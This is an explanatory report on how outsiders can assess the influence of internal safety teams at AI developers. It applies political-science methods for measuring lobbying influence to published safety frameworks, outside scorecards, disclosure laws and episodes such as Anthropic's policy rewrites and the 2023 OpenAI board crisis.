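# How Much Influence Internal Safety Teams Have at AI Developers, and How Outsiders Can Assess It

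## What influence is and how it can be measured

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find, study or limit the harm those models could do. This report calls these groups "safety teams", though their actual names vary. Some staff test new models before release, for instance by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and write up how far they got. Others do alignment research, the search for training methods that make a model behave as its developers intend. Still others draft safety policies and advise managers on whether a model is fit to launch.

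This work can influence four kinds of decision. The first is what the company trains, including which data it uses, which abilities it tries to build, and whether a planned model goes ahead. The second is whether, when and to whom it releases a model. The third is which safeguards it uses, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The fourth is how it divides staff and computing power between safety researchers and product teams, which both want them for their experiments. Resource decisions rarely get public attention, but they can affect release decisions, because a safety team without the computing power to run its tests will have few results to present when the company decides whether to launch a model.

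Outsiders can't easily tell how much safety teams shape any of these decisions. An organisation chart shows whom a team answers to, and a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and who decides how to respond) shows what is supposed to happen. Neither shows what the company would have done without the team. Most of the available tools come from political scientists, who have worked for decades on the same problem with lobbyists.

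### Influence, authority and activity

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews how researchers have tried to measure the influence of lobbying. Following the political scientist Jack Nagel, he defines influence as a causal relation between the outcome an actor wants and the actual outcome. For a safety team, that means the difference between the decision the company made and the decision it would have made if the team's preferences had had no effect. The second decision can't be observed, so all the methods described below estimate it.

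Influence in this sense is different from formal authority, which is the set of rights that a rule, title or reporting line gives someone. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argue in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that possessing the instruments of power is different from having power. In their example, a man in uniform approaches an armed sentry, who levels his gun and orders him to halt, and the man halts. If he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, he didn't stop because of the gun and would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too.

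A veto over launches is one means of influence, but when a safety team uses its veto and the launch stops, the head of product may have been about to stop it anyway because of the same doubts. A team with no veto may get its way by argument or through informal networks that don't appear on an organization chart. Bachrach and Baratz use "power" for compliance won by the threat of sanctions and "influence" for compliance won without threats. Nagel's definition covers both, which is more practical here because, as Bachrach and Baratz admit, people who give way often can't tell whether they did so from fear or respect. The same is probably true of a product manager who yields to a safety lead.

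Activity is also a poor guide to influence. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The survey records leaders' own perceptions, so the result needs some caution, but it is evidence against measuring a safety team's influence by its memos and meetings. Heavy activity can also mislead because, as Dür points out, groups sometimes lobby to please existing members or attract new ones. A safety team might likewise write a long objection mainly to have it on file.

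Finally, a team can be right and have no influence. If it warns that a model will leak private data, and the company launches the model anyway and it does, the team predicted correctly but changed nothing. Accuracy and influence are easy to confuse in hindsight because people remember a warning that came true as an important one.

### Why influence is hard to observe

Dür describes three obstacles to measuring influence in politics. Each has a counterpart inside an AI company.

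The first obstacle to measuring influence is that it runs through several channels. Interest groups lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, and try to get sympathetic people elected or appointed. Businesses may also have what political scientists call structural power, meaning that governments consider their interests without being asked because they could invest elsewhere. A safety team lobbies directly when it writes memos or argues in launch meetings. Its members can also publish research that makes a danger hard to ignore, or help choose the next head of product. They have some structural power if the company would struggle to replace them. An observer who attended every launch meeting would see only the direct lobbying.

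Pressure from other groups also makes a safety team's influence hard to measure. A team that gets nothing it asked for may still have prevented something worse. Suppose product managers want to drop a four-week test, the safety team asks for six weeks, and the test stays at four. The records would show a refused request, even though the test would have been dropped without the team. Influence can also be overestimated. If a regulator or a large customer wants the same thing as the safety team, the team may get credit for a change that their pressure caused.

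Decisions are also made in stages, so looking at only one stage can give a wrong picture of influence. Dür imagines a researcher who watches a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they had shaped the draft before the European Commission approved it. At an AI company, the stages can stretch over months. Developers choose what to train, someone writes the list of tests a model must pass, managers meet about the launch, and engineers then maintain the safeguards or let them weaken. A team that wrote the list of tests might have no reason to speak at the launch meeting. Another team might persuade managers at that meeting to adopt a strict filter, only for an engineer to loosen it a month later when users complain.

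Research on influence over what comes up for decision goes back to *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962). The first face of power is getting one's way when decisions are made, and the second is controlling the agenda. Their later article calls the second practice nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures. A safety team could therefore win every argument about how to filter a model's answers while the question of whether to train the model never came up at any meeting.

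*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes this idea for lumping together nondecisions that somebody brings about covertly and those that come from a general bias in how a community works, and for doing little for empirical research. The criticism seems fair. An executive who strikes "should we build this?" from an agenda may leave evidence, such as an earlier draft or a colleague who remembers. But if nobody at the company would think to ask the question, there is nothing to find, and a researcher can attribute almost any silence to hidden power. Agenda control is still a good reason to study how questions reach a meeting, but the absence of a question doesn't show that anyone kept it out.

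Influence is also hard to measure when people adjust their proposals to the reactions they expect, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. In Bachrach and Baratz's example, a US president sends Congress only the bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes them all, but this perfect record is not evidence that the president has power over Congress. Conversely, in Dür's example, the European Commission is likely to consider how farm lobbies will respond before it proposes any agricultural reform, so the lobbies can be powerful while doing very little.

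Product staff at an AI company may drop a feature because they expect the safety team to object, which leaves no dispute for anyone to discover. The safety team may also build up an impressive list of wins by raising only the objections it expects managers to accept.

### Process tracing

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step to see whether an actor's efforts caused the result. In Dür's account, the researcher works out what a group wanted, what it did to get it, whom it could reach and how decision-makers responded, then checks how far the outcome matched the group's wishes and whether the group said it was satisfied. A well-known example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act. She argued that the group helped get the Act passed. Her evidence was that the group had access to the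 key people, its ideas appeared in the decisions, and its campaign coincided with the relaunch of European integration in the mid-1980s.

To judge whether a safety team delayed an AI launch, a researcher would look for the team's test report, find out who read it and when, and check whether the launch date moved afterwards. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a chip shortage or a bug.

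The great strength of process tracing is that someone who studies one decision closely can learn about nearly everything that affected it and weigh rival explanations. Interviews help because the researcher can put awkward questions to the people involved. The usual error is to treat missing evidence of a causal link as proof that there was no link. If the conversation that mattered took place in private, a strict researcher finds no link and concludes that there was no influence. Dür therefore thinks process tracing tends to understate influence.

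Interviews introduce their own errors. People misremember, and they fit their memories into a tidy story that draws on what they learned later. Their motives can also bias their answers. In the lobbying literature, lobbyists typically claim an impact and officials deny being swayed. At an AI company the incentives could easily be reversed. Executives have reason to tell the public that they listen closely to their safety staff, and a disappointed former employee has reason to say that executives never did.

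There is also no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür discusses a case study of an oil shipping forum that blocked a European compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The study's author judged the forum not especially influential, since it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, because the forum achieved its aims. People could disagree in the same way about a safety team that gets every filter it asks for but never questions a launch.

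Process tracing takes so much work that researchers can apply it to only a few decisions, and they tend to pick ones that caused public disputes. This bias may be severe in studies of AI companies, because outsiders rarely hear about launch plans that product and safety staff settled privately.

### Attributed influence

A quicker method is to measure attributed influence, which is how influential an actor is according to itself, its peers or outside experts. Researchers usually do this with a survey. The method is relatively simple and is likely to cover all channels of influence at once, because someone who rates a group's influence will presumably count private conversations as well as public campaigns.

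However, it measures perceived influence. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that they are weak and the other side is powerful. Outside experts may generalise from one famous case, or repeat what everyone already believes. Asking about influence in general also forces people to average over many issues, so their answers would not show that a team has a large say over safeguards but none over what the company trains.

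Lyons, McKay and Reifler, in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, tested how well self-assessments match results. They used an older set of interviews in which 776 American lobbyists said how many of their client's or organisation's objectives they had achieved on up to five policy proposals. The researchers then looked up what had become of the 77 proposals. Self-rated success was only loosely related to the real outcome, with a correlation of 0.37. Lobbyists said their organisation had achieved all or most of its objectives in about two thirds of answers where their side had won and about a third where it had lost.

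Some of those losers may have been partly right, since a lobbyist can lose the vote and still get a clause softened, and the researchers recorded only whether a proposal went through as worded. But according to the University of Exeter's *Higher earning “elite” political lobbyists overstate their own achievements, study shows*, lobbyists who lived in Washington or had worked in Congress were 5 per cent more likely than others to claim that they had met all or most of their goals, after allowing for what actually happened. Lobbyists for public interest groups were 11 per cent less likely to do so. Safety staff resemble both groups, because they are often well-paid insiders with access to the people in charge, and they often work for a cause whose aims are hard to achieve. So it isn't obvious in advance whether they will overestimate or underestimate their own influence.

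### Preference attainment

The remaining method compares the outcome with what each side wanted and ignores what people say about influence. Vannoni (2016) observes in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that this approach has come to dominate research on interest groups, with little discussion of what it does and does not measure.

Product staff want no extra weeks of testing before a launch. The safety team wants eight, and the company allows two. A simple attainment score divides the distance between the outcome and the team's wish by the distance between the two sides, and subtracts the result from 1:

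attainment = 1 − |2 − 8| / 8 = 0.25

The team got a quarter of what it wanted. Whether it had any influence depends on facts that the formula leaves out.

| Situation | Weeks the team really wanted | Weeks of extra testing without the team | Attainment | Weeks the team added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else would have delayed the launch | 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| A government review would have taken two weeks anyway | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
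| The team asked for eight as a bargaining position | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |

The score is 0.25 whether the team added two weeks or none. The bluffing team got everything it wanted, but an outsider who knew only that it had asked for eight weeks would also give it 0.25. Dür treats this as a critical problem for the method because interviews and documents tend to reveal the positions people take, which may be strategic, rather than what they would settle for.

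Researchers have tried to account for the starting point. In a study of 15 European legislative proposals, Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz took the distance between a group's ideal position and the ministry's initial position, then subtracted the distance between the group's ideal and the final national position. In the launch example, if managers start at zero weeks, this gives 8 − 6 = 2, which is correct if nothing else was pushing for delay. But if managers had tentatively planned a two-week delay from the start because they expected the safety team to complain, the calculation would give 6 − 6 = 0, even though the team was the reason for both weeks.

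In another variant, paired comparisons, the researcher gives a point to whichever of two actors wanted something closer to the outcome, then checks whether influence or something else explains the result. The product staff are two weeks from the outcome and the safety team is six, so the product staff win the point. If the team had wanted three weeks, it would have won the point with the same outcome. Dür notes that the method penalises actors with extreme preferences, and suspects this is why one application to the 1992 climate convention rated the United States as substantially less influential than the European Union and Japan.

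Preference attainment has two advantages. It can detect influence exerted in secret, because the effects still appear in the outcome, and researchers can apply it to many decisions and hope that the errors cancel out. The errors are less likely to cancel out for an AI company, which makes only a few major releases a year. Decisions also differ in importance. Dür gives the example of a group that seems weak because it succeeds on only 20 per cent of issues, though those are the only issues it cares about. Similarly, a safety team may be satisfied if it loses eight arguments about wording but wins two about dangerous capabilities.

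### When the measures disagree

Dür mainly recommends combining methods. Process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, so using both might correct the bias. He also asks what a researcher should do when two methods produce different results, but offers no rule.

Different measures of influence do produce different results. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compares three measures on overlapping sets of organisations, using a survey of 312 groups involved in Swiss energy policy. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale. Each also listed the organisations it considered influential, and the researchers counted the mentions, excluding self-mentions. To measure preference attainment, they compared organisations' public answers to 44 questions from two official consultations with the bills that parliament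 finally agreed.

The three measures had quite different distributions. Nobody mentioned more than half of the organisations as influential, while one got 118 mentions. Preference attainment was more common, with an organisation's stated preference matching the result in 61 per cent of cases. Self-rated influence agreed modestly with reputation, but reputation and preference attainment seemed to have no common trend.

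The results differed more sharply between measures when it came to money. The researchers sorted political budgets into seven steps. Each step up was associated with a self-rating 0.23 points higher and more mentions by others, but also with roughly 5 per cent lower odds of getting a preferred outcome. Whether money appears to buy influence therefore depends on the measure. The negative result is less secure, because it disappeared when the researchers replaced budget with the number of staff who follow politics. The mismatch between reputation and outcomes doesn't depend on that result.

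Oeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the negative link. Richer organisations may rely more on public campaigns, which could work less well. Or the first drafts of the bills may already have given wealthy organisations as much as they could hope for, so any later change in parliament could only count against them. If the second explanation is correct, wealthy organisations scored low because they had already influenced the first drafts.

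Studying a safety team this way would be even harder, because its requests mostly stay inside the company, whereas Swiss organisations publish what they want on each question. Outsiders have to rely largely on reputation, which in the Swiss data did little to show who got what they wanted.

Counting the disputes a safety team wins does not reliably show how much influence it has. Suppose two companies each launch ten models. At one, the safety team objects to five launches and gets its way on four. At the other, the team never objects. The first team may be influential, or it may have objected when it expected to win and kept quiet about the launches that worried it most. The second team may be powerless, with members who have given up objecting. Or product staff may consult it so early, and know its views so well, that every plan is acceptable to it by the launch meeting. To distinguish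 between these explanations, a researcher would need early drafts of the launch plans and would have to ask the people who wrote them what they removed and why.

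## What published charts, titles and safety policies show

Most outsiders who want to judge a safety team's influence start with formal structure, because companies publish their rules more readily than they describe their internal arguments. But one company's "safety committee" may be able to stop a launch while another's can only send the chief executive a memo, so outsiders have to find out what each committee has the right to do.

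### Questions to ask of a formal structure

Suppose a safety group finds that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks, and wants to delay the launch. If the group has a right to advise, managers must hear its objection before they decide. If it has a right to block, the launch can't go ahead until it agrees. If it has the right to decide, it chooses whether to launch. If it has a right of appeal, it can challenge a decision it disagrees with by going to someone above the person who made it, usually the board of directors.

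A right of appeal lets the safety group make sure the board learns of its objection to a launch. Board oversight alone does not ensure this, because a board that can look into any launch it likes may still never learn that the group objected.

The strength of these rights also depends on who controls the group's leadership, resources and rules. If the executive whose launches the group reviews also appoints and removes its head, the group has a reason to hold back some objections. The group needs staff and computing power to run its tests, so whoever sets those amounts can limit its testing. A veto gives the group little power if the chief executive can remove it overnight.

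### What OpenAI has written down

OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Before a launch, staff run automated tests on the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. This group of leaders from several parts of the company judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical capability threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

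When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. It promises to keep its requests as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO names, makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the advisory group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints the chair, who has the last word inside the group, and decides how much to spend on carrying out the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but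 OpenAI describes no procedure for the advisory group to bring a rejected recommendation to the committee or the board. Employees can report violations of the framework, but rejecting the group's advice isn't a violation.

On paper, the group advises, the CEO decides and the board can overrule the CEO. But the group can make some decisions itself at earlier stages. It has the final say on whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and determine what the tests look for. It can also call for deeper testing. This control over what gets reviewed may matter more than a vote at the end, because the group makes no recommendation on a model that the framework doesn't cover.

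OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches but not the advisory group's recommendations, although employees can ask for a summary of them. Outsiders therefore can't count how often the CEO has gone against the group, which is probably the most useful number they could get from this structure.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold and declared Astra its first model to reach it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, with conclusions that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.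 If OpenAI means "may" literally, this is looser than the 2025 rule, under which the group reviews every launch the framework covers.

Job titles reveal less about a safety team's influence than procedures do. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the framework does not give the holder the final say over launches. A company can also reorganize the teams behind a title without changing its published rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers one report of such a change, which OpenAI disputes.

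### Anthropic and the other developers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's test results and safeguards were good enough to proceed. That gave the officer a stronger position than OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, because someone who shares in a decision can refuse to agree.

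The officer's independence depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to ignore or dismiss, which should help him get his way. But he also helps run the research that the policy is supposed to restrain, so he may want much the same things as the other executives. If so, requiring his signature as well as the chief executive's would add little independent scrutiny.

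Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect board members and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. These provisions give the Trust access to information but not the power to stop a launch.

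The other large developers have published less about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's framework in 2025, plans for handling a model that had reached a warning threshold went to internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, for approval. Meta left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team, and Microsoft left them to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. xAI said it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main danger.

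| Company and edition | Who advises | Who decides on a launch | Who can overrule | Who appoints the safety lead or group | Who controls resources for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's delegate | Board | CEO or delegate | CEO or delegate |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff, through written reports | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; the board and Trust are informed | Not stated | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees |
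| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not stated | Councils approve the response plan; launch decision not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Not stated | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff, through written assessments | Executives for AI governance or delegates | Board oversight, powers not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

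The empty cells mean that outsiders have no published rule to hold those companies to, but safety staff there may still have influence. Google DeepMind's councils might stop launches regularly, and xAI's engineers might listen to whoever raises a concern. A fuller row doesn't show that safety staff are strong. OpenAI's row is complete, but four of its five answers are the CEO or a body that the CEO appoints.

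### How outsiders score the documents

Several organisations score such documents. The most detailed attempt is by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

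The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the researchers weight each criterion within a group by how important they consider it. The governance group covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

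Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent. A policy that never mentions the practice gets 0, a bare acknowledgement gets 10, partial treatment with few details gets 25, and a well-developed commitment with small gaps gets 75. Firm promises score higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its policy describes the Responsible Scaling Officer in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The median score was zero. Anthropic would have scored the same even if its officer had never disagreed with the chief executive, because the score depends on how the policy describes the role.

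| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

Anthropic's overall score is the average of its scores in the four groups: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance but by only one point overall, so the overall score is a poor guide to internal authority. Even the governance score combines factors that are relevant to a safety team's influence, such as who takes part in decisions, with factors that mostly aren't, such as how much the company tells the public.

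The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. On governance it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent, the widest gap in any of the four groups. This suggests that companies could write much better governance rules today by borrowing from one another.

Readers have two reasons to be careful with the ranking. First, SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, as the researchers disclose, and G42 came second on governance. This doesn't make the score wrong, since a company advised by the people who wrote the scoring criteria should do well on them, but it shows that a high score can reflect how a policy is drafted. Second, the Anthropic scores apply to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

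The larger problem is that the scores measure only the written policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company will score too low if its practices are stronger than its document, and too high if it doesn't follow through on what it wrote. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria also reward companies for describing a process, whether or not it is a good one, so a policy could gain marks for stating clearly that the safety team has no veto.

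Two readers can also get quite different impressions from the same documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the same twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found accountability measures in all twelve, conditions for halting a launch in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. SaferAI gave the median company 20 per cent on governance. Both are fair descriptions of the policies, because METR counted whether an element was present, and counted intentions to set up oversight as accountability, while SaferAI rated how specific and firm the commitments were.

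The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, assesses more than safety policies. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains in its AI Safety Index. One domain, governance and accountability, covers things such as a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. Outside experts give letter grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. No company got better than a C+ overall in either 2025 edition.

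The Institute's survey has the advantage that it can reveal facts no policy contains, such as how staff may raise a concern. But companies choose whether to answer, and the graders mostly cannot check what they say. SaferAI scores what companies have published, and the Institute also considers their survey answers, but neither observes companies making decisions.

The order of companies depends on the evidence used. SaferAI ranks Meta (21 per cent) just above Google DeepMind (20 per cent) because Meta makes more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, and the Institute's index also places Google DeepMind higher. These scores provide very little information about which company's safety staff have more influence.

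### What the law makes companies disclose

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for its most capable models. The developer must describe, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own processes. It must also publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

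The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In the opening commitment, which METR (2025) quotes in an annotated comparison of drafts, signatories "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". A separate commitment requires them to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at each level of the organisation, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. A template that METR (2025) wrote for companies has a heading for each of these requirements.

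The clause on resources covers staff, money, access to information and computing power, which a safety team needs to make use of its formal rights. Most entries in the table above contain no information on these resources. However, signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary, so the public may not learn how a company supports its safety staff even if the regulator does.

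OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little a company may choose to publish under these rules. Released in May 2026, it serves as both OpenAI's California framework and the public summary of its European one. The section on responsibility is less than a page long. In it, OpenAI names the two subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and the EU, assigns the directors of its Irish company to oversee serious risks for EU purposes, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more about launch decisions. It names no individuals and gives no budget or staff numbers.

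The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and several other officers may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes then go to the board's safety committee and to the Irish directors "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't state whether either body must approve them. The legal department's role is understandable because the framework exists to satisfy the law, but it means that the law has given some formal authority to a department other than the safety team.

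The same split has appeared at Anthropic, which published a compliance framework in December 2025, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called the framework the weaker of the two and objected that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his list of complaints. If breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a fine, companies have an incentive to promise less there and keep their ambitious promises elsewhere.

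The fine can reach one million dollars for each violation of a developer's own framework, which is a small sum for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Still, the duty to comply gives safety staff somewhat more leverage, because someone who says "this launch would break our published framework" is raising a legal problem, and general counsel will probably want to hear about it.

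### When the company rewrites the rule

A written rule constrains a company only as long as the company keeps it, and Anthropic's pause commitment is the clearest example so far. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. At least on paper, this gave safety staff a powerful argument, because they only had to show that a model had crossed the capability threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, without having to convince anyone that a pause was wise.

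Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer hold itself to a pause. It instead promised to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from its models. In Calvin's summary, the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

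Anthropic's argument for the change has some merit. If one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, less careful people may end up building the same dangerous models. OpenAI had already included a similar idea in its Preparedness Framework, which lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. An absolute rule that a company would abandon under pressure may also be less useful than a modest one that it will keep.

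But the change does move authority inside the company. Under the old text, safety staff could point to a rule, and anyone who wanted to continue had to explain why it didn't apply. Now safety staff have to persuade executives to pause. They may well succeed. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin, one of the costly decisions he cited was a delay to the company's Mythos model. If safety staff brought about that delay, they had influence without needing a rule, but executives may have delayed the model for their own reasons, and the policy doesn't show which happened.

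The published record doesn't show who wanted the rewrite either. Under version 2.2, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's version history dates every edition and often lists the changes, but it doesn't record what the safety staff or the trustees thought of them. Safety staff might have opposed version 3.0, or they might have written it because they thought the old rule was unworkable.

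Smaller amendments can also matter. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company called the revision minor, and there may have been good technical reasons for it. But an outsider who checked only whether the launch met the standard would have missed that Anthropic had just made it easier to meet.

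### When the people with formal power lose

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It controlled the non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and nobody had a right to overrule the decision.

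Altman's removal lasted only days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

OpenAI's board kept its legal authority throughout, but it would have been left running a company with almost no employees. The staff and Microsoft had no formal say, but they won because OpenAI couldn't function without them. A table of decision rights doesn't show this kind of structural power.

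The episode is weaker evidence about safety teams than people sometimes assume. The board wasn't a safety team, and WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. The board's defeat was also only partial, since Altman accepted an investigation into the events and returned without a board seat, which he didn't regain until March 2024. A safety team that vetoed one launch might provoke much less resistance than a board that removed a popular chief executive whose staff had a lot of money at stake.

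But it does show that a right to decide needs backing from people who can enforce the decision. A safety team with a written veto would want to know whether engineers and the board would support it, and what would happen if a major investor objected. Safety researchers with no veto could also have real power if many of their colleagues would resign alongside them.

### Why the rules are still worth having

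It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that written rules are only for show. They do several things that goodwill doesn't.

The most obvious effect of published safety policies is that they create records. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several places where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month testing interval ended. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. None of these lapses was dramatic, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but outsiders know about them because the policy set rules to compare with what happened.

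Anthropic responded by deciding to track compliance better and by extending the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, poor-quality tests. A sceptic will see a company that missed a deadline and then moved it, though the longer interval could produce better tests. Outsiders can debate the change because both the old rule and the new one are public.

Published deadlines also help safety staff compete for resources, because a researcher who needs computing power for a project is in a better position if the company has publicly said when it will be finished. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists former goals with their target dates. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its public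 bug bounty combined. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, so this is modest evidence of safety.

Outsiders can also use a published rule to work out what to ask. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September 2026 it declared that Astra had reached it. Because of the rule, outsiders have a particular reason to ask which safeguards OpenAI had specified, and when. Judging whether the company followed the rule would take a close study of the decision.

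All of these benefits depend on someone checking, and most companies have nobody whose job is to check. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on involving internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who test whether a company's controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they test. Banks and other large companies commonly have them. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2023 that AI developers need them too, partly because a board that hears about risks only from executives may get an incomplete picture.

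Internal audit would be especially useful for studying a safety team's influence, since outsiders can make almost none of the checks that auditors could. At OpenAI, auditors could compare every recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group with the decision that followed and tell the board how often the CEO rejected the advice, whether the promised safeguards were implemented, and whether the group had enough time and staff. They could also review early drafts of the launch plans.

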